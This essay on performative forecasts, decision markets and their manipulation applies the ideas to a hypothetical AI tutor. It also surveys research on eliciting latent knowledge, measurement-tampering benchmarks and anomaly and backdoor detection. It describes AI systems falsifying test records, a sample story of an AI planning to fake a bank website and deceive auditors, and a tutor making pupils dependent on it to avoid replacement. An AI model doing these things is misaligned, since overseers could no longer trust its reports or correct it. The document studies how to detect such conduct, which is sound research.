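The only fixed point is 0.5, where the expected Brier loss is 0.25. If the forecaster reports 1, the pupil's chance of success rises to 0.8. The forecast is then wrong by 20 percentage points, but the expected loss falls to 0.2² + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.20 because the result is more predictable. Reporting 0 lowers the pupil's chance to 0.2 and gives the same loss. The best-scoring forecasts are therefore certain success and certain failure, although both are inaccurate and the second seriously harms the pupil.

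*Incentivizing Honest Performative Predictions with Proper Scoring Rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) proves that the reports with the best expected score generally don't match what the forecaster believes will happen after the report. For events with two possible outcomes and a limited influence from the forecast, the paper shows how to design scoring rules that bring the best-scoring reports as close as one likes to a fixed point, which is a report that does match that belief. This is impossible in general with three or more outcomes. Even where it works, it only makes the forecast accurate, and an accurate forecast could still send the pupil to the wrong set in the example of the two maths sets.

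Competition between forecasters may remove their incentive to influence the outcomes they forecast. Della Penna describes a 2024 proposal by Hudson to score forecasters jointly in a zero-sum contest. If two forecasters have the same information and each is paid only the difference between their own score and the other's, making the outcome more predictable raises both scores equally, so neither is paid more for doing it.

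### Forecasts that nobody reads

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong proposed a different solution, which he called a counterfactual oracle. An oracle here is an AI system that only answers questions. A random device occasionally hides the answer from everyone, and the system is scored only when this happens. An answer that nobody reads can't influence the outcome, so the system scores best by predicting what would happen if nobody read its answer.

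The company could hide the forecasts for a random 5% of pupils until the late test and score only those. It would then need 20 times as many pupils to score the same number of forecasts. The scored forecasts would also predict only what happens when the school doesn't see them. If 40% of similar pupils pass when the school doesn't see a forecast, the best report is 0.4, even if showing it to the school would lower the pupil's chance to 10%. This is harmless when people react little to forecasts, but it can mislead a company that relies on the forecasts to predict the effect of its own announcement.

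Hiding forecasts can also solve the problem of choosing between hints. Suppose the company hides the forecasts for 10% of pupils, tosses a coin to choose between A and B for them, and scores only those cases. Everyone else gets the better-looking hint. Each pupil has a 5% chance of getting the worse hint, which again lowers the success rate by 0.03. The company no longer has to multiply any scores by 20, but it discards the results of the other 90% of pupils.

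A forecast is harder to hide for two years than for a day. It can still affect the pupil's result if another program that plans her lessons can read the stored forecast.

### Forecasters trained by a loss

Most of these proofs concern experts who want money. Training adjusts an AI forecaster towards reports that score well, so similar problems can arise without payment, depending on how the developer collects the results.

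Training on old school records avoids most of these problems. Teachers chose those hints long before the forecaster existed, so its forecasts can't affect which results it sees. The difficulty starts when the company uses the forecaster to choose hints and then retrains it on the results. If it wrongly gives hint A a 5% chance of working, the company never uses A and so never gets the results that would correct the error. This can happen even if nothing rewards the forecaster for lying. The company therefore still needs to give every action some chance of being chosen, both to let the forecaster learn and to keep it honest.

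Learning from live results can also produce manipulation. Wang and Pfeiffer (2022), in *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems*, simulated a decision maker choosing between two urns. Each urn contained either two-thirds or one-third red balls, and the decision maker wanted one with two-thirds. Several simple programs, each trained by reinforcement learning on its own score, received private evidence about the urns and took turns revising a shared forecast. When the decision maker chose at random and divided each score by the probability of the choice made, the programs quickly learned to report accurately, and together they learned as efficiently as a single program with all the evidence. When the decision maker always took the better-looking urn, manipulative reports emerged, though the decisions were often surprisingly good.

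These programs had only a few adjustable numbers each, so the simulation shows that ordinary training can find such manipulation, but not how often training a large language model would find it. Training may also miss it, because a lie lowers the forecaster's expected loss only if it changes the decision. If the true chances are 45% and 40%, understating the first by two points slightly raises the expected loss without changing the decision. Understating it by just over five points makes the company switch hints and lowers the expected loss by 0.0075. Random variation in the reports is more likely to bridge a small gap like this than the gap between 0.7 and 0.1, and the chances for the tutor's hints would usually be close.

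The forecasts also depend on the training algorithm. In the example where the pupil's confidence depends on her forecast, suppose the company repeatedly refits the forecaster to the latest results, as if the forecasts had not affected them. A forecast of 0.8 leads to a pass rate of 0.68, the next forecast of 0.68 leads to 0.61, and the forecasts settle at the fixed point of 0.5. A reinforcement-learning algorithm that tries different forecasts on different pupils and compares how the forecasts score can instead learn to give extreme forecasts, which score better, without representing why they do.

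Turtel and colleagues' method offers some protection. It samples several forecasts for each question, scores them against the same result and rewards only the differences between them, much like Hudson's competition. The company could extend it to hints by sampling four forecasts and picking one at random to decide which hint to use. Suppose three are honest and one gives A only 0.05. If the false one decides, the company uses B and all four get the same score. If an honest one decides, the company uses A and the false forecast's loss is 0.42 higher than the others'. An honest forecast among three false ones would have the same advantage whenever it decided. This works only if the samples differ, because forecasts that make the same mistake get the same score.

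These payment schemes are not equally useful for training AI forecasters. Dividing by the probability is a standard tool in machine learning, where the large multipliers make training noisy rather than raising payments. Developers often cap the multipliers, but then the probabilities no longer cancel exactly and the proof that the scheme rewards honesty no longer holds. Rewards for recommendations are easy to use in training, as Chandak and colleagues' formula shows, but they train the forecaster to bring about good recorded results, much as the tutor itself would be trained. Compensation is the least useful, because the company must know what private interest it is offsetting. If training had given an AI forecaster a tendency to favour certain outcomes, nobody would know how much to deduct.

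## Selection bias and manipulation in decision markets

The payment schemes described so far deal with forecasters who gain by misreporting. A decision market can mislead the company even when every trader tries to predict correctly, because its prices may reflect something other than an action's effect.

### Voting on goals and betting on methods

Hanson developed decision markets into a proposed form of government called futarchy, which he describes in *Shall we vote on values, but bet on beliefs?* (2013). Voters would say what they want, and their elected representatives would oversee the measurement of national welfare. Traders would show how to achieve it by betting on how high welfare would be with and without each proposed policy. A company could use the same method to decide whether to dismiss its chief executive, by comparing what traders would pay for its shares if the executive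 stayed or left.

Suppose the tutor company, which already has the late test as its goal, is deciding whether to give a pupil extra practice every week. It runs a decision market on the two choices. Contracts on the option it chooses pay $1 if she passes the test, and contracts on the option it rejects are refunded.

Hanson's slides *Conditional Markets* build the same prices from ordinary contracts. Suppose a contract that pays $1 if the pupil gets extra practice costs 50 cents, and one that pays $1 if she gets it and also passes costs 21.5 cents. Dividing the second price by the first gives a 43% chance of passing with extra practice. If the same calculation gives 62% without extra practice, a company that follows the market will withhold it.

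### Accurate prices that give bad advice

Both of those prices could be accurate even though extra practice helps every pupil. Suppose half of all pupils are struggling and would have a 30% chance of passing without it, while the others would have a 70% chance. Practice adds 5 percentage points for everyone. The company can see who is struggling but the traders can't, and it gives practice to 80% of struggling pupils and 20% of the others. The pass rates are then

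with practice: 0.8 × 35% + 0.2 × 75% = 43%

without practice: 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 70% = 62%.

The traders have correctly predicted how pupils who get practice will do. But practice is a sign that a pupil is struggling, so the difference between the prices doesn't measure the effect of practice.

The blogger Dynomight objected in *Prediction market does not imply causation* (2022), and again in 2025, that prices in conditional markets estimate P(Y | a), the chance of success among cases where someone takes the action. A decision maker instead needs P(Y | do(a)), the chance of success if she takes the action regardless of what would normally lead to it.

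A promise by the company to follow the market would keep its own knowledge out of the decision, but would not be enough to remove the problem, as Dynomight's example of two coins shows. Coin A has a 60% chance of heads on each flip. Coin B is a trick coin that gives the same result every time, with a 59% chance that this result is heads and a 41% chance that it is tails. The organiser will flip the coin with the higher price, pay $1 per contract on it if it lands heads, and refund all bets on the other coin.

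A is slightly more likely to land heads, so a contract on A should cost more. But suppose a trader expects others to discover B's nature before the market closes. If B always lands tails, its price will collapse, the organiser will flip A, and the trader will get her money back. If B always lands heads, she will receive $1. Her expected profit from buying B at a price u is therefore

0.59 × (1 − u) + 0.41 × 0,

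which is positive at any price below $1. A contract on A is worth only 60 cents.

### A limit on every payout rule

Dynomight also proved that no change to the payouts can make traders always bid what they believe. In the theorem, a trader pays x, the market closes at price y, and the outcome is z. The organiser can choose any payout f(x, y, z), but if y is below some level c, the organiser doesn't take the action and has to return x.

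Suppose two teachers are considering a new style of hint. Both think there is a 50% chance that the market will close below c, in which case the hints will be rejected and bids refunded. If it closes higher, both expect 70% of pupils to pass with the hints. If it closes below c, one thinks 60% would have passed with them, and the other thinks 10%. Overall, one expects the hints to give a pass rate of 65%, and the other expects 40%. But any given bid has the same expected payout for both, because they disagree only about the case where their money is refunded. They will therefore bid the same amount, and at least one bid won't match the bidder's belief.

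The theorem assumes that a low price always rules out the action and that the trader can't move the closing price. It therefore doesn't apply to a company that sometimes uses the hints despite a low price, which fits Chen and colleagues' finding that every action needs some chance of being taken. The theorem also concerns a belief averaged over every price at which the market might close. The company needs only the best estimate given what traders know when it decides, so a payout rule that fails the theorem's test could still lead to good choices.

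### Two trials on Manifold

Manifold is a prediction-market website where most betting uses play money. *Experiments with Futarchy*, an article from its newsletter, describes how the user Bolton Bailey ran the two-coin market there. He arranged for coin B's type to become public 24 hours before trading ended. B's price soon rose to about 90%, and it stayed far above A's even after another user added more markets to correct it.

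The trial shows that traders understood the value of the refund, but not that the market gave bad advice, because the news came before the decision. Following the market would give heads about 84% of the time (0.59 + 0.41 × 0.6), compared with 60% from always flipping A. According to the article, the set-up was also artificial, since real decision makers rarely know the exact odds or when someone will reveal the answer.

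In another trial, a user named Tumbles played rock-paper-scissors against the market in a best-of-seven match, which the market won 4–3. Each day he committed to a move in secret and opened contracts on rock, paper and scissors. The contract with the highest price at 4:20 pm became the market's move. Bets on that move stayed open and paid out if the market won the whole match. He refunded bets on the other two moves. He could bet too, but not in the last 12 hours of a round.

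According to the article, this probably wasn't a meaningful test. Two players choosing at random would each win half of such matches, so one narrow win is almost no evidence about the method.

### Hanson's reply

Hanson, in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, accepts that B's price is biased but says that the bias arises only if new information arrives after the market sets a price and before someone makes the decision. In Bailey's trial the bias had disappeared by the time the market closed.

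Dynomight had answered this with a version in which nobody knows when the market will close. Each day the organiser draws a number from 1 to 30. A 1 closes the market immediately, a 2 reveals B's nature, and any other number does nothing. The market is therefore as likely to close before the news as after it. If traders expect B to keep the higher price until then, its price satisfies

u = ½ × 0.59 + ½ × (0.59 + 0.41u),

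which gives about 74 cents. When the market closes early, the organiser flips B although A is the better coin.

That mistake lowers the chance of heads by only one percentage point. But by the same formula, a trick coin with a 45% chance of always landing heads would trade at 62 cents, and the organiser would flip it instead of a coin with a 60% chance of heads.

Hanson agrees that it would be a mistake to follow such prices, and offers several ways to avoid them:

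- People with inside information can trade, or can tell the traders what they know.
- The decision maker can announce when the decision will come and make it immediately after measuring the prices.
- If the right moment is uncertain, each market can include waiting as an option, so that traders bet on A, B or a later decision.
- The decision maker can sometimes choose at random and use prices that apply only to those cases.

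Deciding at random can lead to bad choices, so Hanson's essay *Decision Selection Bias* suggests randomly rejecting only about 5% of the proposals the market would have accepted. A reader objected that this helps only if traders can bet specifically on the random cases. The objection seems right, because if the market would accept half of all proposals, fewer than one rejection in 20 would be random, and the price for rejection would mostly reflect the non-random rejections.

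Hanson also claims that the bias is rare. In his essay's main example, traders know only the range of possible share prices with and without the current chief executive, while the board knows the exact figures. The market then favours keeping an executive whom the traders, on their own information, would dismiss. Hanson chose this case to be as bad as possible, and found few problems when he varied the correlation between the two share prices. But these cases are all variations on one diagram, so they don't show how often the bias would occur in real decisions.

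One critic argues that the bias can arise even when prices alone decide. Suppose a market is deciding whether to build a half-billion-dollar bronze bull in Times Square, which would slightly reduce national welfare. If traders expect the market to approve such a luxury only in good times, they will pay more for contracts that count only if it is approved, which helps get it approved. This can happen only if traders know things about the economy that prices don't yet reflect when the market closes, because otherwise approval would reveal nothing new. The dispute therefore depends on how fully a real market's prices can reflect traders' knowledge before the decision.

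There is little evidence on this from real organisations. In the mid-2000s, Ford ran internal markets on how well new car features would do in customer research if Ford tested them. Traders were too optimistic about features with low and medium prices. The same critic suggests that traders took a decision to test a feature as a sign that managers knew something good about it, but ordinary overoptimism could also explain this.

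### How long a false price lasts

A trader can also move a price on purpose. A 2004 review concluded that such attempts had little effect except for a short time. In a 1998 experiment, an economist placed large bets on randomly chosen racehorses and cancelled them about 12 minutes later. The bets' effect on the odds vanished within about 20 minutes.

In a 2009 theoretical paper, Hanson and Ryan Oprea argued that a manipulator can make a market more accurate, because anyone who pays too much for a contract offers a profit to whoever corrects the price. That profit gives other traders a reason to study the question. This works only if enough traders can find out the truth and have the money to bet on it.

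Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, tested how well traders correct false prices. Between December 2023 and April 2024 they picked 817 markets on Manifold and randomly raised the price by 5 percentage points, lowered it by 5 or left it alone. The initial 10-point gap between the raised and lowered groups shrank to 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60 days.

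In their model, prices don't recover fully for two reasons. Traders have limited money and dislike risk, so they don't bet enough to undo the whole change. They may also treat the new price as evidence that someone knows something they don't, and change their own beliefs to match.

Some markets were harder to move than others. The first row of the table compares questions that also appeared on Metaculus with those that didn't. Each of the other rows compares markets at or above the median for a feature with those below it.

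| Feature | Gap after a week, more of it (points) | Gap after a week, less of it (points) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same question on Metaculus | 5.3 | 7.7 | 0.10 |
| Trading in the last 24 hours | 4.9 | 8.1 | 0.04 |
| Total trading | 6.9 | 8.1 | 0.19 |
| Comments | 6.9 | 8.4 | 0.07 |
| Number of traders | 6.7 | 8.3 | 0.06 |

All five differences are in the direction the model predicts, but only the one for recent trading is significant at the 5% level. Rasooly and Rozzi also didn't assign these features at random, so something else about busy markets may protect them.

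These markets were small, with an average of 27 traders. Rasooly and Rozzi left out any market that would have cost more than 200 units of play money to move, an amount users could buy for $2. They repeated the experiment in 110 markets whose currency users could exchange for dollars, moving prices by 4 points at an average cost of $15.72. Prices partly recovered, but a gap remained on each of the six days for which they had measurements from every market. Nobody has run such an experiment in markets worth millions. Rasooly and Rozzi's model suggests that a price change of a given size might last longer there, because it would cost more to reverse.

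Random decisions can make manipulation cheaper if the market refunds most bets. The critic of the bronze bull imagines officials who toss a coin between two contractors in 1% of cases and let bets stand only then. In the other 99%, they refund all bets but still choose the contractor with the higher market price 80% of the time. A contractor who bets heavily on itself wins the job in about 79% of cases and risks its money in only 0.5%. It could stake nearly 160 times what the job is worth, lose the whole stake whenever its bets stand, and still break even on average.

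Honest traders must tie up as much money as the contractor to correct the price, and they have the same small chance of being paid. A reader suggested that these traders could buy collateral that exists only if the bets stand, at about half a cent per dollar. Wang and Pfeiffer's contracts, described earlier, also avoid the discount for manipulators. They give no refunds and pay more when the action taken was unlikely, so a buyer who overpays by 10 cents expects to lose the full 10 cents.

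### Proposers who trade

Someone who writes a proposal and also trades on it has further ways to cheat. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* (2026) describes several in organisations that issue a cryptocurrency token. In its examples, an organisation adopts a proposal if traders value the token at least 2% more with the proposal than without it.

Suppose an organisation's token is worth $1.00 without the proposal, and a proposer asks for $300,000 to arrange a partnership that would cost $180,000 to deliver. If the proposer does nothing after approval, the token will be worth $0.99. The proposer offers to buy any number of tokens at $1.02 if the proposal passes. Doing nothing would then lose the proposer $0.03 on each token bought, so the proposer is better off delivering only if sceptics sell more than 6 million. If they sell 4 million, the loss is $120,000, which is less than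 the cost of the work, so the proposer takes the money without delivering. If they sell 10 million, the loss would be $300,000, so the proposer does the work and the price turns out to be fair.

A proposer can also discourage sceptics from betting by leaving out details. Suppose a sceptic thinks there is a 60% chance that a vague proposal is bad and a 40% chance that the proposer is hiding good news. Betting against the proposal would earn her $26,000 in the first case and lose her $60,000 in the second. Her expected loss is $8,400, so she doesn't bet, although she thinks the proposal is probably bad.

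Proposers can also exploit the selection bias directly. For example, a $600,000 advertising campaign might have a 20% chance of including a valuable partner and bringing in $1.2 million, and otherwise bring in $100,000. On average it loses $280,000. But if traders expect to learn about the partner before the vote, the price for approval will mostly reflect the case where the news is good. The proposer has a reason to submit the plan before anyone knows whether the partner will join.

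A proposer can also gain by making rejection worse for the organisation. For example, a firm might ask for $500,000 for services worth $100,000 and threaten to withdraw its support if the organisation refuses. The token would be worth $0.99 with the deal and $0.965 without it, so the deal passes. These prices are accurate, but following them rewards the firm for making the threat.

The post's remedies include enforceable contracts, random decisions, letting people who own no tokens bet against a proposal, and rejecting vague or threatening proposals before trading starts. Some of these need human reviewers, who could approve their own harmful proposals and block other people's.

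A reader replied that traders would lower a token's price by more than the amount taken, because an organisation that approves one bad payment may approve others. He said he would value one project's token 5–10% lower if the project approved an overpaid job that cost only 1–2%. The post's author answered that this protection relies on the same selection bias that other proposers exploit. The post's examples show that such schemes are possible, but they use invented numbers and the post reports no real attacks, so it doesn't establish how often anyone would try them.

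### When the price is an AI's reward

These arguments concern organisations that use prices to make decisions. The tutor company could also use the price as the tutor's reward, and training would then have the same faults.

In the example of extra practice, the tutor would earn 0.43 for giving a pupil practice and 0.62 for withholding it, so training would lead it to withhold practice even though practice helps every pupil. The company could prevent this by showing the traders everything the tutor sees. Apart from random sampling, the tutor's choice depends only on the situation x, so traders who know x learn nothing more about the pupil from the choice. Inside information may therefore be easier to share for an AI tutor than for a company's directors. Traders could still learn something about the tutor from its choice. If versions that give a certain good hint also tend to give away answers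 later, traders will mark the hint down.

Small markets would be a bigger problem. A tutor gives each pupil thousands of hints, so a market on each hint would have very few traders. On Manifold, prices that had been pushed by 5 points were still almost 3 points off on average after two months, and two hints may differ by only a fraction of a point. The company would do better to run a few large markets on general teaching methods.

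If the tutor can trade, it has a reason to buy contracts on its own success. A human manipulator loses money on such trades, but the tutor is penalized only if the company subtracts its trading losses from its reward. The full losses become known two years later, long after the higher price has shaped its training. The company could instead subtract losses as soon as other traders bring the price down, but that can be slow. Rasooly and Rozzi found that only a quarter of the price change had disappeared after a week.

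Banning the tutor from trading would conflict with Hanson's advice to let insiders trade, since the tutor may know more than anyone about how it will teach. The company could publish the tutor's information while keeping the tutor out of the market. The ban would also have to cover other copies of the same model that trade.

Even without an account, the tutor can influence what traders read. Rasooly and Rozzi suggest that well-chosen comments might move a price, though they didn't test this. Automated traders already do much of the trading on Manifold, and a tutor could learn which phrases they overrate, just as it could with a single AI forecaster. Training could also lead the tutor to use the proposers' methods without planning to cheat. It might write vague lesson records that discourage sceptics, or promise revision sessions that raise the price and then skip them once it has earned the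 reward.

The equivalent of a threat would be harder to spot. Suppose the company runs a market on whether to replace the tutor. If the tutor has taught pupils so badly that they can't work without it, traders will correctly expect them to do worse after a change, and the company will keep the tutor.

Needing a gatekeeper is less of a problem for the company than for a project meant to run with nobody in charge, because the company can do the job itself. It could have someone else write the lesson records, and it could withhold the reward until the promised sessions have taken place. But its reviewers would still have to recognise a vague plan or a dependent pupil, which requires some of the judgment the company hoped to get from the market.

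## Predicting the measurements instead of the facts

Traders who bet on a pupil's late test get paid according to the result the school records. An AI forecaster trained on former pupils also learns to predict recorded results, because the company has nothing else to train it on. The record usually matches the fact. But if the tutor finds a way to falsify the record, an accurate prediction of the false result will give the tutor a high reward.

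Let Y be 1 if a pupil can pass the late test unaided, as before, and let R be the result in the school's files. The company wants to raise the average of Y, but a predictor trained on the files estimates

E[R | x, a].

Suppose that after ordinary lessons 60% of pupils can pass unaided, and the files also show 60% passing. A second method gets pupils used to secretly consulting the tutor on their phones during tests. Only 40% of them can pass unaided, but the files show 95% passing. A perfect predictor of R gives the second method 0.95 and the first 0.60. A cruder predictor that didn't account for the phones might give the second method 0.40, and so favour the ordinary lessons. Better data and larger models improve a leading indicator that tracks the real outcome weakly, but here they make the reward worse.

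### The diamond in the vault

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center, illustrate this failure with an imaginary building called the SmartVault, in which an AI system guards a diamond. The system works in three steps:

1. A predictor takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next.
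2. People judge whether the predicted footage looks good, and another model learns to predict their judgments.
3. A search program looks for the actions with the best predicted judgment, and the system carries them out.

Many of these action sequences are too complicated for people to follow. One might stop a thief, while another might let the thief take the diamond and make the camera show a false picture of it. The predicted footage looks the same in both cases. But the predictor can forecast the false picture correctly only if its internal calculations somehow represent the tampering. Christiano and his co-authors call the problem of getting at this information "eliciting latent knowledge". It is latent because people can't see it in the predictor's output.

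*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* considers adding a second output to the predictor, called a reporter, which uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. People can train the reporter on simple cases where they are sure of the answer. But two very different reporters would do equally well on those cases. One is a direct translator, which converts the predictor's own picture of the situation into human terms. The other is a human simulator, which works out what a person would conclude from the footage and the actions.

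For the tutor, the company might ask the reporter whether a pupil can solve equations unaided. The two reporters would answer as follows.

| Case | Recorded result | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pupil learned | Pass | Yes | Yes |
| The pupil didn't learn | Fail | No | No |
| The pupil cheated and a teacher would notice | Pass | No | No |
| The pupil cheated and no teacher would notice | Pass | No | Yes |

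Only the last case separates them, and the company can't label it correctly. If teachers mislabel some of these cases as honest passes, training will favour the human simulator, because it makes the same mistakes. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) states the general obstacle, that a training objective can't depend directly on anything the developers don't observe.

### Attempts to find better training data

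Christiano and colleagues look for training data that would rule out the human simulator. They treat the search as a game in which a "builder" proposes a method and a "breaker" describes a case where it could fail.

The first proposal is to have a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label what really happened. An observer might check the camera software for three weaknesses and miss the one the operator used. A reporter that imitates the observer would then get the label wrong. A reporter that checked for every weakness a person could think of would get the label right, but it would still miss an attack based on physics that no human understands.

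The builder next suggests using AI assistants to extend human understanding, so that people can label such attacks too. The breaker replies that training a network to predict may take much less computation than explaining to people what it has learned. The builder then proposes searching directly for the change to people's own model of the world that would give the best predictions. The resulting model might contain nothing that corresponds to a diamond or a robber, in which case people couldn't use it to say whether the diamond was safe.

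These are worst cases, and Christiano and colleagues say it isn't obvious which reporter would result from training. The direct translator might be easier to learn, since the predictor has already inferred what is happening. The tutor company also has an easier task than the owner of the vault, because people can think of most ways to falsify a school test. The company could have staff try to falsify results without teachers noticing, then train the reporter on the true labels. The risk would grow as the tutor got better at finding methods the staff hadn't considered.

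Other proposals change how developers train the reporter. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describe one that compares two situations with identical footage, one with the diamond safe and the other with it stolen. A human simulator must give the same answer in both, so the proposal is to reward reporters whose answers differ. However, a reporter could also earn this reward by responding to an irrelevant hidden difference. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training a model under oversight of varying quality, telling it how good the oversight is each time, and then asking it in deployment to behave as if an ideal evaluator were checking. This depends on the model generalising correctly to an evaluator better than any it encountered in training.

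### Real and fake positives

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) made the vault problem testable. Measurement tampering means making several measurements look good without bringing about the outcome they were meant to measure. Every example in these benchmarks has several measurements, because a single yes-or-no measurement gives a detector little information.

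Each dataset has trusted and untrusted examples. The trusted ones are simple enough that people can be sure the measurements match the facts. The untrusted ones are harder, and some contain tampering, but the detector isn't given labels showing which. An example whose measurements are all positive is a real positive if the outcome happened and a fake positive if it didn't.

| Dataset | Fact to detect | Measurements | Training examples | Fake positives |
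|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond | A diamond object is still in a list after two programs have acted on it | The list's greatest shine, greatest hardness and printed contents | 25,000 | 8% |
| Stories | An AI has really made its target profit | Three checks by an auditor | 3,825 | 13% |
| Text properties | A text meets a certain condition | Three features of a rewritten version | 5,313 | 2% |
| Function correctness | A program is correct | Its results on test cases | 113,560 | 4.5% |

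In one fake positive from the diamond dataset, a program changes the code that reports the list's shine and contents. Another program then replaces the diamond with a rock that is just as hard, so all three measurements are positive.

The score, called the AUROC, is the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen real positive above a randomly chosen fake one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. For comparison, Roger and colleagues also trained detectors on the true labels, which would be unavailable in practice, and treated the resulting score as a ceiling.

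All the methods start from a language model, and most first train it to predict the measurements. Several then use a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations. The main methods were:

- Simple baselines: train only on trusted examples, or train on all the measurements and hope that the model is less confident when there has been tampering.
- Probing for evidence of tampering: train a probe to tell trusted examples from untrusted ones whose measurements disagree, then see whether it also detects tampering that fooled every measurement.
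- Dirtiness probing: train a probe to tell trusted positives from untrusted positives, in the hope that fake positives look stranger than real ones.
- Probing after concept erasure: remove the information about whether all the measurements are positive from the activations, then train a probe on trusted examples.
- Exclusion fine-tuning: train the model on each separate measurement, but leave out untrusted positives when training it to predict whether all the measurements are positive.

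On the diamond dataset, probing for evidence of tampering scored 0.93, dirtiness probing 0.91 and exclusion fine-tuning 0.89. The paper's discussion says the best results almost match the ceiling, but its results section says they don't come close. On the text dataset, the first two methods beat the baselines but stayed well below the ceiling. On the program dataset, none of the three did significantly better than the baselines. The researchers' post, *benchmarks for measurement tampering detection*, concludes that no technique reliably came close to training on the true labels.

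Even at 0.93, a threshold that rejects nearly all the fake positives can also reject many real ones. Roger and colleagues set a threshold without true labels by fitting two overlapping bell curves to the scores. They aimed to let through 5% of the fake positives, and 3.8% got through. If the two groups' scores followed normal curves with equal spread, this threshold would also reject about 38% of the real positives. In the untrusted diamond data, the share of fakes among all-positive examples would fall from 20% to about 1.5%.

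The best method relies on failed tampering leaving evidence. If an AI system hacks only one of two cameras, their footage will disagree. Roger and colleagues point out that their text and program datasets lack this feature, since a wrong program can pass some tests and fail others without tampering. School results are similar, because pupils often pass one test and fail another without cheating. A probe trained on such disagreements might learn to recognise tired or inconsistent pupils instead of falsified results.

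### The profit target and the auditor

Of the four datasets, the stories dataset is the closest to a reward for long-range plans. GPT-4 wrote stories about an AI that must earn a certain profit by a deadline. Each story describes the AI's plan but stops before the AI carries it out, so a detector has to judge the plan in advance.

In one story, an AI called Argos has two years to make $1 billion, and plans to patent inventions in quantum computing, genetics and renewable energy. In another, an AI has two months to make $5 billion and decides to deceive its overseers instead. It plans to copy the bank's website, send the auditor a fraudulent email with the new address, invent transactions, and create voices for the imaginary customers in case the auditor phones them.

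GPT-4 then predicted what an auditor would find in three checks: looking at the bank's website, phoning the bank, and examining transactions and contacting the other parties. A check counted as positive only if it showed enough profit and nothing suspicious. The researchers labeled the fact itself by asking GPT-4 whether the account would "actually (in truth)" contain the money.

Roger and colleagues made the two kinds of plan hard to tell apart. Some AIs in the untrusted stories earned real money by hacking or forgery, so a crime didn't prove that the profit was fake. In other stories, outsiders tampered with the records to make the AI look unsuccessful. The trusted stories were all in very simple English, so a detector also had to work despite a change of style.

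Probing for evidence of tampering did best, followed by dirtiness probing and concept erasure, but all three fell well short of a nearly perfect ceiling. The baselines and exclusion fine-tuning failed, and some scored below 0.5, meaning they tended to rank fake successes above real ones. On an easier version of the stories, tampering probing and dirtiness probing separated real successes from fake ones almost perfectly.

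Another version exposed a weakness in the best method. The researchers added a statement to each story about whether the auditor's checks would disagree and whether there would be evidence of tampering. The probe then performed poorly, apparently because it had learned to predict whether the overseer would find evidence of tampering rather than whether tampering had occurred. Such a probe would approve tampering that left nothing for the overseer to find. Retraining the whole model from scratch to predict evidence of tampering worked much better, with some versions scoring 0.90 to 0.95. But the probe's mistake could become more likely as predictors improve, because a predictor that forecasts audits well is likely to represent what the auditor will notice.

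Both the facts and the audit findings in this dataset are GPT-4's opinions. The nearly perfect ceiling shows only that a smaller model could learn to reproduce GPT-4's answer about the money, not that it could tell whether a real company would make a profit.

For the tutor company, the plan would be two years of lessons and the auditor would be whoever runs the late test. Roger and colleagues expect that in practice overseers will track only consequences that appear quickly, perhaps within a week, so measurements two years away would have to be predicted. They suggest that this would be safe if the predictions were the AI system's own best guess, because the system couldn't then exploit a gap between what it expects and what will happen. But training can reward an error that the system doesn't recognise, which is how over-optimisation usually arises.

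### Looking for unusual reasons

A detector could also look for cases where a model reaches its prediction in an unusual way, without identifying the tampering itself. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* introduced this approach as a follow-up to the center's work on the vault. In the trusted cases, the model predicts that the camera will show a diamond because the diamond is there. If it later makes the same prediction because someone will tamper with the camera, its internal calculations should differ.

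Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested this on models they had trained to behave in two ways. The models answered as well as they could if a question mentioned Alice or one of a group of similar names, and used a faulty rule if it mentioned Bob or a name from another group. The detectors learned from easy questions with Alice-like names, then had to pick out the Bob-like cases among hard questions with new names.

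Johnston and colleagues found no detector that worked for every model and task. The best one had an average AUROC of 0.936 on Mistral 7B but only 0.791 on Llama 3.1 8B. On Llama's non-arithmetic tasks, average scores were all below 0.8 and many were close to chance. The best detector could also use unlabelled examples from the test set, which makes it suitable for gradually reducing a familiar kind of failure. Catching the first falsified result would require a detector that had seen only trusted examples, and those detectors did somewhat worse.

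In earlier versions of these datasets, every normal example mentioned Alice and every anomalous one mentioned Bob, so a detector could succeed by recognising the name. Adding more names lowered the scores on most tasks, often by a lot. Similarly, if staff wrote all the falsified examples for the tutor's detector, it might learn to recognise their writing style.

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) describes a method that makes many slightly altered copies of a model and measures how the loss on a new example changes from copy to copy. If that loss rises and falls together with the loss on trusted examples, the model is probably handling the new example in the same way as the trusted ones. Otherwise, the method flags it. The method avoids reading the model's activations because other researchers had shown that an attacker can make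 harmful behaviour produce normal-looking ones.

They tested this mainly on backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model behave as an attacker wants. On image models, the method's average effectiveness rating was 0.93 across seven attacks and four datasets, compared with 0.83 for the next best method. On language models, its AUROC was at least 0.98 for several kinds of backdoor, including some disguised to evade methods that read activations.

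These are the strongest detection results so far, but a backdoor is unusually separate from the rest of a model's behaviour. Lyons Keenan and colleagues argue that the method succeeds because a backdoor has to work without disturbing the model's normal answers, so it depends on parts of the model that those answers hardly use. A predictor may forecast a falsified school result using nearly all of the calculations it uses for an honest one, plus one extra fact about the phones. Their experiments don't show that the method would detect that difference.

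### Harder test models

A method for extracting hidden information can also look good because the test was too easy. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) examined models that researchers had built to withhold answers. Some of these models revealed the answers after a few rounds of questions or a little unrelated training. Success on such a model is weak evidence that the method would work on one that is harder to question.

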